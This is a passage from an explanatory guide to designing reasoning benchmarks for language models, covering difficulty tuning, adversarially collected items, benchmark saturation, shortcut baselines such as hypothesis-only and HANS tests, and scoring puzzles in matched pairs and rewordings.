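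The resulting settings show that size predicts difficulty poorly. In seven of the 15 types, the most obvious measure of size does not increase from easy to hard. Hard Sudoku grids are the same size as easy ones but start with 33 numbers filled in instead of 41. In a puzzle about Korean words for relatives, the hard version has two or three steps of family relationship instead of four or five. The reference model's accuracy still fell from 77% to 31%, because the hard version has 112 irrelevant remarks instead of 15 and tends to ask about close relatives whose names are easy to confuse.

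The satisfiability puzzles grew from 9 variables to 14, but the number of clauses per variable also rose, from 4–6 to 8–12. In random 3-SAT, a solver needs less search at such high ratios. The comparison is rough because each of these puzzles has exactly one solution, unlike ordinary random ones. Still, someone who had tuned the generator by solver effort would probably not have chosen those settings.

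Difficulty levels set for one model are useful only if the same puzzles are also hard for other models. Choi and colleagues tested 15 other models and excluded three that scored below 3% overall. For the remaining 12, accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task. They also retuned four tasks using each of two different reference models, and the order of difficulty held in seven of the eight cases when they tested the puzzles on another model. But GPT-5.5 averaged 84.9% across all the tasks, compared with 52.3% for the reference model, so a puzzle labelled hard may be easy for a stronger model.

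The labels are also approximate for the reference model. If its true accuracy at some setting is 25%, its score on 100 puzzles will usually be between 17% and 33%. A tester who keeps adjusting the setting until a score falls inside the band will sometimes stop at a score that is there by luck. When Choi and colleagues generated new puzzles for eight tasks, 20 of the 24 sets stayed within their bands and the other four missed by at most seven points.

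*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that tests a similar skill, because leading models were scoring over 90% on the older benchmark. The researchers revised each new task until two reference models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini reasoning model, both scored below 70% on it.

In one of the original tasks, the model had to work out whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" are true. Making the expressions much longer had almost no effect on one of the reference models. The researchers read its answers and found that it was writing a line of Python to evaluate each expression. They replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which stopped this method from working. The new version was harder, but it also tested knowledge of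 capitals. A tester who keeps adding difficulties until a model fails can easily change the skill being tested, and should compare each revision with the original list of dimensions.

The new tasks were hard for other models as well. The best general-purpose model answered 23.9% of the questions correctly, and o3-mini, the best reasoning model, answered 54.2%. Some of this difficulty came from length. The questions were on average about six times as long as the old ones, and some models scored below chance because they reached their length limit before giving an answer.

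In a third approach, people write items that a model gets wrong. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where a person writes an example, sees the model's answer at once, and tries again if the answer is right. Other people then check that the model really was wrong. People write the items in rounds, each against a newer model. The table shows how often the attempts succeeded on the first four tasks.

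| Task | Examples | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech detection | 41,255 | 43.9% |

People who write items to fool a model can find weaknesses that no automatic generator was built to test. When one inference set was collected this way, models scored over 90% on the older inference benchmarks SNLI and MNLI, but no more than 50% on the new set's second and third rounds. The work is slow, though, and gets slower as models improve. In the later rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten by paid online workers fooled the model. Each example cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents for SNLI and MNLI.

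### The case against selecting for one model's errors

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to building a benchmark from the examples that a chosen model fails. Selecting examples this way can make equally good models look very different. Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 puzzles, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 200 puzzles that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores about 80%. If the tester keeps only the puzzles that B failed, the scores are reversed.

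Selection also reduces the test's coverage. If A handles every two-term rule correctly, the selected puzzles probably contain few such rules, so a later model that cannot handle them would lose almost no points. Bowman and Dahl think this rewards developers for making models that are "different without being better". A developer could even avoid A's training data so that the new model makes different mistakes.

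In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models in turn to filter four existing datasets. The filter trains many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the examples and removes any example that most of the classifiers get right. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

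The models' ranking changed depending on which model had done the filtering. A model did especially badly if it came from the same pretrained model as the filter. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the rankings depended heavily on questions without a clear answer. This is a general risk of choosing items by error rate, because an item with a wrong answer key also looks hard.

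Phang and colleagues give a less worrying explanation for the changes in ranking. When every model scores close to chance, a few lucky answers can move a model several places, so the rankings would be unstable even if the filter were fair. They found similar results on two sets that people had written to fool models, but two sets were too few for firm conclusions.

Many newer benchmarks use a panel of models and drop the questions that too many of them answer correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that this still puts the panel's members at a disadvantage. Suppose a panel has four models, and a question stays only if fewer than two of them solve it. If exactly one of the other three solves a question, the question stays only if model A fails it. Including A in the panel therefore removes only questions that A gets right, and can never raise A's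 score.

A panel seems to have a smaller effect than a single adversary. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, Li found that panel members also scored lower on the same problems in a different prompt format. When half the panel came from one line of models, other models in that line lost a little too, although they had not voted. On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept from an older test, MMLU, unusual changes in model rankings occurred mainly near chance-level scores and among descendants of Llama 2, a line that had held half the votes. Li did not establish any ranking reversal among the panel's own models and models unrelated to them.

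Defenders of the method accept much of this. Kiela and colleagues recommend targeting several models with different designs, so that the items don't depend on one model's quirks. They also recommend keeping the items from every round and combining them with ordinary text, so that the test covers average cases as well as the worst ones. They admit that nobody can allow for models that don't exist yet. Kazemi and colleagues warn that comparing their reference models with others may be unfair, but expect the problem to disappear once newer versions replace the reference models.

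Bowman and Dahl see a place for contests in which people try to fool several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one was to fool. Each system then faces examples aimed at its own weaknesses, which removes the unfairness shown by the arithmetic above. They want these contests to supplement an ordinary benchmark that has broad coverage and reliable answers.

The objection is weaker against tuned generators. If a tester finds a setting at which a reference model solves a quarter of the puzzles, and then samples new puzzles at that setting, the model's lucky and unlucky answers during tuning do not affect which individual puzzles appear. Its results have still influenced the settings, and its score will be close to 25% by design, so the tester should leave it out of the ranking. Including easy settings as well protects the test's coverage. For the rule puzzles, a tester can start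 with the planned combinations of size, density and rule length, run two or three unrelated models on all of them, and add more puzzles at the combinations where those models make the most errors. The tester then doesn't have to remove a puzzle because one model happened to solve it.

### Saturation

A test that is hard today may not stay hard. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields, was designed to be difficult for the best models. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best score was 8%. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. Tools may account for part of the increase, but the best model now answers most of the questions correctly.

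In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of saturation in 60 language benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart and are near the highest achievable. If the scores are close together but low, they call it stagnation, because a better kind of model may still score higher.

To measure this, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error, which indicates how large a gap chance could produce:

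*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for a high index, including 14 that scored at least 0.9.

That result depends on how they calculate the noise. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, 100, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. The standard error is then about 3.4 points, *R* is about 0.6 and the index is 0.70, just high enough for the test to count as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the standard error would be 0.34 points and the index almost zero, because a two-point gap on so many questions is very unlikely to be chance. When they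 used the full question counts, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high even when every model is doing badly. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough estimate that includes some benchmarks on which scores are low but have stopped improving.

The study also examined what might protect a benchmark from saturation. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, although that trend alone was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Writing items from templates and asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice also made no clear difference. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. Benchmarks with more questions also seemed to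 last longer, but this is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index for the same gap.

More questions do help to separate models, but near the top of the scale a tester needs a great many. The number required is roughly proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the accuracy and *d* is the difference to detect. For 80% against 81%, this is 0.16 / 0.01² = 1,600. For 98% against 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, it is 0.0196 / 0.001² = 19,600, or about 12 times as much. Bowman and Dahl put the increase even higher, at two orders of magnitude.

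If a test covers the whole skill and models saturate it, they may simply have the skill. But scores are just as high when a test leaves out the hard part of the skill, as with T5 on small food puzzles.

### Three ways to keep measuring

The usual response to saturation is to write harder items, as in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that this will become more expensive. In their model, an item separates the leading systems best when its difficulty is close to what they can do, because a question that all of them solve or all of them fail can't be used to rank them. As systems improve, useful questions therefore have to come from ever rarer experts. Esposito and Zhang assume that costs rise faster and faster and did not measure this, but the assumption is plausible for subjects in which only specialists can write and check a question.

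For rule puzzles, the tester can generate fresh, harder items without new experts by increasing the number of foods. The tester can then report the largest size at which a model still gets, say, 75% right, rather than accuracy at one size. For T5 on hard food puzzles, that limit was between 20 and 30 foods. This measure cannot saturate until the puzzles become too large for the solver or too long for the model to read. Results from different years remain comparable if the generator's other settings stay the same.

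This works only if size makes the puzzles harder in the intended way. Longer expressions made no difference to the model that was using Python, and the puzzles in *NOLLI* often became harder without growing. Very large puzzles may mainly test whether a model can keep track of a long text. The tester should therefore check that accuracy falls as size increases, and compare large puzzles near the threshold with equally long ones far from it. If a model fails on both, length is a likely cause. Many important skills have no such generator. For example, nobody can write a program that produces harder and harder legal arguments together with the correct verdicts.

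The third response is to get more information from items that models already solve. Two models may both answer correctly even though one goes straight to the solution and the other makes several false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether transcripts, the full records of how models solved a task, can reveal such differences in ability.

The researchers simulated saturation with results from existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they used the models from the previous half-year as references and selected the questions that the best three reference models had all answered correctly. They then used only correct solutions to these easy questions to predict how well new models would do on the remaining, harder questions. In the most successful method, pairwise judging, a language model compares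 two transcripts and judges which shows more ability. The researchers converted these judgements into predictions using the reference models, whose abilities they already knew.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the reference models. This baseline is easy to beat because it doesn't account for new models usually being better than old ones. Methods that scored transcripts one at a time, or used features such as transcript length, had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline overall.

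| Subject | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work in many steps and use tools. Hiding the models' reasoning more than tripled the error in coding, which matters because many companies do not release their models' reasoning. Even without the reasoning, pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six commercial models the researchers tried in coding.

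The method failed when reasoning models first appeared, in early 2025. In mathematics, the error was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models but 6.20 for five reasoning models, and the judges greatly underestimated all five. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error to 3.37, still far higher than for the non-reasoning models. The judges had learned what a capable solution looks like from older models, and what they had learned did not apply to reasoning models.

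Reading transcripts takes less work than writing a new test, and it can help rank similar models until a harder test is ready. But it assumes that new models solve problems much as old ones do, so it is least reliable when a new kind of model arrives. In a test for dangerous capabilities, underestimating such a model is a more serious mistake than overestimating it. Harder items don't depend on that assumption, because the model has to solve them.

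## Scoring so that guessing and shortcuts do not pass

The answer to a rule puzzle is usually a single word, however hard the puzzle is, and a model can give the right word for the wrong reason. The simplest reason is that one answer is more common than the others. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from two tests of visual understanding. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the answer in none of the 42 that mention one. A model can learn such patterns from training questions made by the same generator, without seeing the test.

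### Answering from half the question

The best-known case is natural language inference, where the model has to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. This should be impossible without reading the premise. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets. On six of them, it clearly beat always giving the most common answer. On SNLI it scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On another dataset it scored 86.6%, higher than the 80.6% reached by the best published system, which could read both sentences.

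In the same year, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% on SNLI with an off-the-shelf text classifier that saw only the hypotheses. They traced the clues it used to how paid online workers had written these sentences. Each worker read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the true sentence, workers often generalised, for example by calling a dog an "animal". For the uncertain one, they added a reason or purpose. For the false one, they used words such as "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, where the example turned two dogs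 running through a field into "animals outdoors".

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test into easy items, which their classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three inference models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Most of its correct answers were on easy items, but 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give, so the model was not relying on these clues alone.

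Deleting the easy items can create new clues. If a tester removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in the other two classes, and a model can learn that "no" rules out a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the answers instead. Items written by language models also contain clues. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that see only the hypothesis do well on these items too. Classifiers trained on one language model's items did better on other models' items than on SNLI, which suggests that language models share some writing patterns.

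### Word overlap and HANS

Some clues lie in the relation between the two sentences, so a classifier given only one sentence can't detect them. In the training data for the inference benchmark MNLI, a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise follows from it in 2,158 examples and doesn't in 261. A model that always predicts that such a hypothesis follows would be right on 89% of these examples.

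*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to check whether models make this assumption or either of two narrower versions of it.

| Assumption | Premise | Conclusion that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made of the premise's words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| Any run of consecutive words follows | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
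| Any complete clause follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

HANS has 30,000 items generated from templates. The assumption gives the right answer in half of them and the wrong answer in the other half. McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, that did well on MNLI. The models were almost always right on items where the assumption worked, but mostly scored below 10% on the others, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every item wrong when the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

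A single average would have hidden this. Accuracy of nearly 100% on one half and nearly 0% on the other averages to about 50%, which looks like guessing, but the models were applying a rule very consistently. The tester has to report accuracy separately for each possible correct answer.

The items were not unreasonably difficult, since three linguists averaged 97% and 95 paid online workers averaged 76%. The workers did about equally well on both halves, so their mistakes probably had other causes.

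Potts (2020), in the lecture *Adversarial testing*, asks whether such failures are the fault of the model or of the data used to develop it. For HANS, the evidence points mainly to the data. When McCoy and colleagues enlarged the training set by about 8% with 30,000 examples like those in HANS, most of the models did very well on new HANS items. But the improvement did not always extend to types of sentence left out of the additional training. BERT scored 0% on one such type, valid conclusions from passive sentences, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the added examples, which included many passive sentences with invalid conclusions.

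### The same logic problems from a different generator

Problems generated without human writers can still contain clues to the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using simple problems about a person called Alice. Each problem has some facts, such as "Alice is smart", some rules, such as "If smart, evil", and a question, such as whether Alice is evil. The rules contain no "not", so a program can answer by applying them one after another until nothing new follows. The researchers also worked out by hand a set of parameters with which BERT solves all problems of up to ten steps, which showed that the network was large enough for the task.

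They then trained BERT in the usual way on problems from two generators. One picks facts and rules at random, then works out what follows. The other first sets which statements will be true, then generates facts and rules consistent with those truth values. Both can produce every problem in the problem space, but with different probabilities. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent by the number of reasoning steps.

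| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Answers first, slightly modified | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

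The correct method for solving a problem does not depend on which generator produced the problem, so a model that had learned the method would do well in every row. Training on both generators helped, but a small change to one of them still brought accuracy at six steps down to 55.2%.

BERT had learned, among other things, to use the number of rules to predict the answer. Adding a rule can make a new statement provable but can never make a provable one unprovable, so the answer is more likely to be "true" in problems with many rules. Among the rules-first problems with 80 rules, it was "true" 92.7% of the time. When the answers were balanced for each number of rules up to 80, the accuracy of the BERT model trained on the original problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% at six steps. On the answers-first problems, a model trained on the balanced problems scored 68.1% at six steps, compared with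 57.3% for the model trained on the original problems.

Balancing one feature leaves others, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and these are more revealing in combination. In one group of problems with the same number of facts and rules and nearly the same average rule length, the answer was "true" 99.1% of the time. To balance this group, the tester has to keep the 0.9% that are false and an equal number of true ones, which is 1.8% of the total. Filling the group to its original size therefore takes

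1 / 0.018 ≈ 56

times as many problems. The researchers conclude that removing every such feature is not feasible.

BERT had trained on hundreds of thousands of problems from a single generator, so it could easily learn that generator's quirks. A current general-purpose model may not have had that practice, unless its developer trained it on the same public generator. A tester can guard against learned quirks by writing a second generator that produces the same kind of problem by a different method and comparing the scores.

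### Baselines to run before testing the model

Before testing any model, the builder can measure what score someone would get without the skill being tested. Three kinds of baseline cover most of the cases above.

| Baseline | Method | Example for rule puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Give the most common answer every time | Always answer "satisfiable" |
| Partial input | Hide something essential and train a model on the rest | Delete every "no" and "not" |
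| Simple features | Train a small classifier on counts | Use the numbers of foods, rules and negations |

Deleting the negations from a rule puzzle leaves nothing to solve, because a recipe with every food obeys any set of if-then rules without negations. A model that still predicts the original answers must be using clues rather than solving the puzzle. The builder should run each baseline separately at every size and density.

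Partial-input tests often only ask an existing model to answer with part of the input removed. Brown and colleagues recommend also training a model on the test itself. They divide the questions into five parts, train a language model on the text and answers of four, and test it on the fifth without images. They repeat this until every question has been used for testing. The difference between the model's scores before and after training shows how much it can learn from patterns in the test.

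Training raised scores by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, both of which use questions generated from templates. It made almost no difference on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge with images. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, presumably because its original training had covered the subject. A builder can change the templates to remove a pattern, but a question that people can answer from general knowledge needs replacing if the test is meant to measure vision.

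The check took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench. A classifier that uses simple features trains in seconds on an ordinary computer and shows which features matter. For questions about an object's size, the classifier relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers, for example, are all about the same size.

Brown and colleagues also tried removing the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench. A video model fine-tuned on questions from the same templates scored 57.1 on the full test with the videos and 44.7 without them. After they removed 54% of the questions, it scored 48.7 and 32.0, so the gap grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number at random left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. But the filter removed 85.7% of the medium questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of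 the easy ones, so the filtered test covers a different mix of skills. For rule puzzles, it is better to change the generator than to delete some of the puzzles it produces.

Multiple-choice tests have a further weakness, because the wrong options may look different from the right one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing would give 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 10%. It also scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag. The cleaning had lowered the scores of models that read the options without being trained on them, but not the score of a model that was trained on them.

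Such a result shows that a shortcut exists, but does not show that a given model uses it. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model need not rely on the options when it can also see the question. A good score without the question may also come from real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a question with the options soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it worked out that the question was probably about recycling. To tell these cases apart, *BenchMarker* has the model guess the missing question and checks whether the guess means the same as the original. A low baseline score does not rule out shortcuts, since a stronger classifier may find clues that a weak one missed.

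Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the answer options, let the model write its own answer, and have a second model compare it with the correct one. For a satisfiable rule puzzle, the tester can go further and ask for a recipe, which a program can check against every rule. But an unsatisfiable puzzle has no valid recipe, so a model can still guess the verdict.

### Scoring puzzles in pairs

Another approach is to make the guess useless. Here are four rules that no recipe can obey:

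1. If no carrots then apples.
2. If carrots then apples.
3. If apples then carrots.
4. If carrots then no apples.

The first two rules together require apples, the third then requires carrots, and the fourth forbids apples, so no recipe can obey every rule. If we delete "no" from the fourth rule, it becomes a copy of the second, and a recipe with carrots and apples obeys every rule. The two versions form a matched pair, as in contrast sets, and a model that only counts rules and foods will get one of them wrong.

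Zhang, Chen and Chen made such pairs from the unsatisfiable formulas in their study, which had 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable. They first tried reversing one literal by adding or removing a "not", then replacing one literal with a different variable, and then deleting a clause. They stopped as soon as MiniSat found the formula satisfiable. This worked for every formula and gave them 70 pairs at each size.

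They score the pairs with what they call the Accurate Differentiation Rate:

rate = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

Suppose a model gets a share *s* of the satisfiable formulas right and a share *u* of the unsatisfiable ones. Its accuracy is (*s* + *u*)/2, and its rate must lie within these bounds:

max(0, *s* + *u* − 1) ≤ rate ≤ min(*s*, *u*) ≤ accuracy

For example, suppose a model is right on 80% of the satisfiable formulas (*s*) and 70% of the unsatisfiable ones (*u*). Its accuracy is 75%, but the share of pairs with both answers right can be anywhere from 50% to 70%. It is 50% if no pair has two wrong answers, and 70% if every pair with a wrong answer on the satisfiable formula also has one on the unsatisfiable formula.

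| Strategy | *s* | *u* | Accuracy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "satisfiable" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answer from the number of rules | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for each formula | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solve all satisfiable formulas and 60% of the others | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Solve everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coin must be right about both formulas to win a pair, so it wins 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs. The second row assumes that both formulas in a pair have the same number of rules and that the model calls half of the pairs satisfiable. This model has the same accuracy as the coin, even when accuracy is measured separately for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, but its rate of pairs won is different.

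The table also shows that a model can score above zero without any skill. A coin flip scores 0.25, and a guesser that strongly favours one answer scores less. Zhang, Chen and Chen report that models without a reasoning mode typically scored below 0.2 at 25 variables or more, while their accuracy stayed near 0.5. These scores are consistent with guessing, since a model that ignored the formula and randomly answered "satisfiable" 80% of the time would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

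The rate cannot exceed accuracy, so a lower rate is not by itself evidence of a shortcut. GPT-5 scored 0.77 for accuracy and 0.60 for the rate on a set of graph-colouring problems, which the researchers took as a sign that ordinary measures overstate reasoning. But if mistakes fell independently on the two members of each pair, an accuracy of 0.77 on both kinds of problem would give a rate of about 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.59. A rate well below this product would suggest that the model often gives both members the same answer.

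On 3-SAT formulas with 25 variables, GPT-5's rate was 0.79. If it solved a share *k* of the pairs completely and guessed at random on the others, its rate would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and a rate of 0.79 gives a *k* of 0.72. Guessing therefore can't account for most of this result.

At 50 variables, GPT-5's rate was 0.35, but only about 20% of the runs finished, and most of the others timed out. The 0.35 must describe only finished pairs, because the rate could not have been above 0.2 if unfinished runs had counted as wrong. At most 14 of the 70 pairs finished, and counting the rest as wrong would give a rate of 0.07 or less. The researchers left this result out of their graph, and it reflects the time limit more than GPT-5's reasoning.

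Zhang, Chen and Chen also translated the formulas into two other kinds of problem with the same answers: vertex cover, which involves choosing a limited number of points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them, and packing objects into a three-dimensional space. Across all the models, verdicts on a formula and its translation agreed 75.3% of the time for vertex cover and 80.2% for packing. The researchers see this as evidence that satisfiability is a good guide to related tasks. However, a model that answers "yes" to everything would agree with itself every time. The rate is a stricter measure, and GPT-5's fell from 0.79 on the 25-variable formulas to about 0.27 on their vertex-cover versions.

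The method needs a reliable oracle and a small edit that changes the answer, so it suits timetables and program checking better than essay questions. In this study, the satisfiable formula was always the edited one and sometimes had one fewer clause, which is a faint clue to the answer. The builder can avoid this by starting half of the pairs from satisfiable formulas, and can check the finished pairs with the simple-feature baseline.

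### Scoring the same puzzle in different words

The two members of a pair can also have the same answer. Jiang and Zhai (2026) argue in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a model has a competence only if it answers correctly at every problem size and in every equivalent wording. By this standard, a single failure shows that the model lacks the competence, though no finite test can prove that the model has it.

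Their generator puts a number of people in a line and describes each neighbouring pair, for example "Amy is in front of Bob". It shuffles these sentences and asks whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. Half of the correct answers are "yes". For the equivalent version, it rewrites some sentences the other way round, as in "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles everything again. CheckList's invariance tests make similar changes, but they only check that the answer stays the same. Jiang and Zhai divide the results into three shares, for pairs with both answers right, both wrong, and exactly one right. Average accuracy is then

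accuracy = both right + (exactly one right)/2

With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original prompts correctly and 68.5% of the reworded ones. It got both versions right in 56.8% of pairs and both wrong in 10.5%. In the other 32.7%, it got only one version right, so its success depended on the wording. With four names, it got both versions right in 97.0% of pairs.

A model's overall accuracy can stay about the same even when individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. Across all sizes, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original prompts and 72.0% on the reworded ones, but in 32.9% of pairs it got exactly one right. Some of this may be randomness in the model's output, so Jiang and Zhai sent the same prompt twice to the two larger models. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time and GPT-5 93.7%. When they rewrote and reshuffled all the sentences, agreement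 fell to 79.7% and 81.2%, so most of the inconsistency came from the changes to the prompts. Verma's renamed pigeonhole formulas, on which Llama 3.3's accuracy collapsed, are a more extreme case.

Jiang and Zhai also compared two wordings of if-then rules about invented words, "If a and b, then c" and "c holds whenever a and b hold". The average scores on the two wordings differed by less than two points for all eight models. But each model got exactly one version right in 18.0% to 31.6% of pairs.

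Consistency alone is weak evidence that a model can do the task. A model that always answers "yes" agrees with itself every time and gets both versions right in half of the pairs, so GPT-4.1's 56.8% is less impressive than it looks. For rule puzzles, the tester can combine the two kinds of pair by writing a satisfiable puzzle and its unsatisfiable twin in two wordings each, and giving credit only when all four answers are right. A constant answer then scores zero, and guessing each answer at random scores 1/16 on average, about 6%. This scoring also magnifies occasional errors. A model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 81% of the time, so the tester should report ordinary accuracy as well.

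GPT-4.1 and the other models in the main comparison answered with little or no reasoning. The next table shows how GPT-5.4, a newer model, performed when Jiang and Zhai varied its reasoning effort. The first three columns of results are theirs, and the last follows approximately from the formula above.

| Names | Effort | Original | Reworded | Same answer to both | Both right (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
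| 4 to 1,024 | None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 69% |
| 4 to 1,024 | Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 95% |
| 4 to 1,024 | Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98% |
| 4 to 1,024 | High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99% |
| 2,048 | None | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 48% |
| 2,048 | Low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 50% |
| 2,048 | Medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% | 58% |
| 2,048 | High | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 63% |

With up to 1,024 names, medium or high effort removed nearly all the errors. At 2,048 names and high effort, GPT-5.4 still did well on the original prompts but poorly on the reworded ones, and none of its answers was cut off. However, the rewritten sentences all came from one end of the line in the shorter reworded prompts but were scattered along it at 2,048 names, so Jiang and Zhai do not attribute the drop to length alone.

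They also acknowledge that a model can answer the question without following the chain. The person at the front of the line appears in only one sentence. If that sentence is "Amy is in front of Bob", and Amy is one of the two ends, she must be in front of everybody. A correct answer for 1,024 names may therefore require finding one sentence among 1,023, rather than 1,023 steps of reasoning. Models that fail are still failing a very simple task, but their failures don't show how many steps a model can take. Asking about two people in the middle of the line would remove this shortcut.

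An earlier version of the generator had a worse flaw. Each prompt begins with a list of all the names, and this version printed them in the order in which the people stood. After training on such prompts, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored at least 99% at every length up to 2,048 names. Jiang and Zhai report that they found a discrepancy by comparing matched wordings and later traced it to the ordered list. When they shuffled the list, the model's accuracy fell to 62.3% on the original prompts and 66.1% on the reworded ones. The accuracy of a larger model without this training, Qwen3.5-27B, also fell, from 90.5% with the ordered list to 77.3% with a shuffled one.

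## Giving the model a fair chance to show what it can do

A test can also fail a model that has the skill. A model might work out that no recipe obeys the rules of a 50-food puzzle but reach its output limit before it writes the verdict. It might write "impossible" when the marking program accepts only "unsatisfiable", or take "either ... or" to mean exactly one when the puzzle allows both. In each case, the model loses the point without making a mistake in logic. Thinking time matters as well. GPT-5.4 put people in order far more accurately with more reasoning effort. If a company's product can run a solver program, a test without one will underestimate what customers can do with the product.

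### Separating the skill from the obstacles

Firestone proposes three ways of making comparisons between people and machines fairer, with examples from image recognition.

- Give people the machine's limits. Image networks label some patterns of grey bars "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
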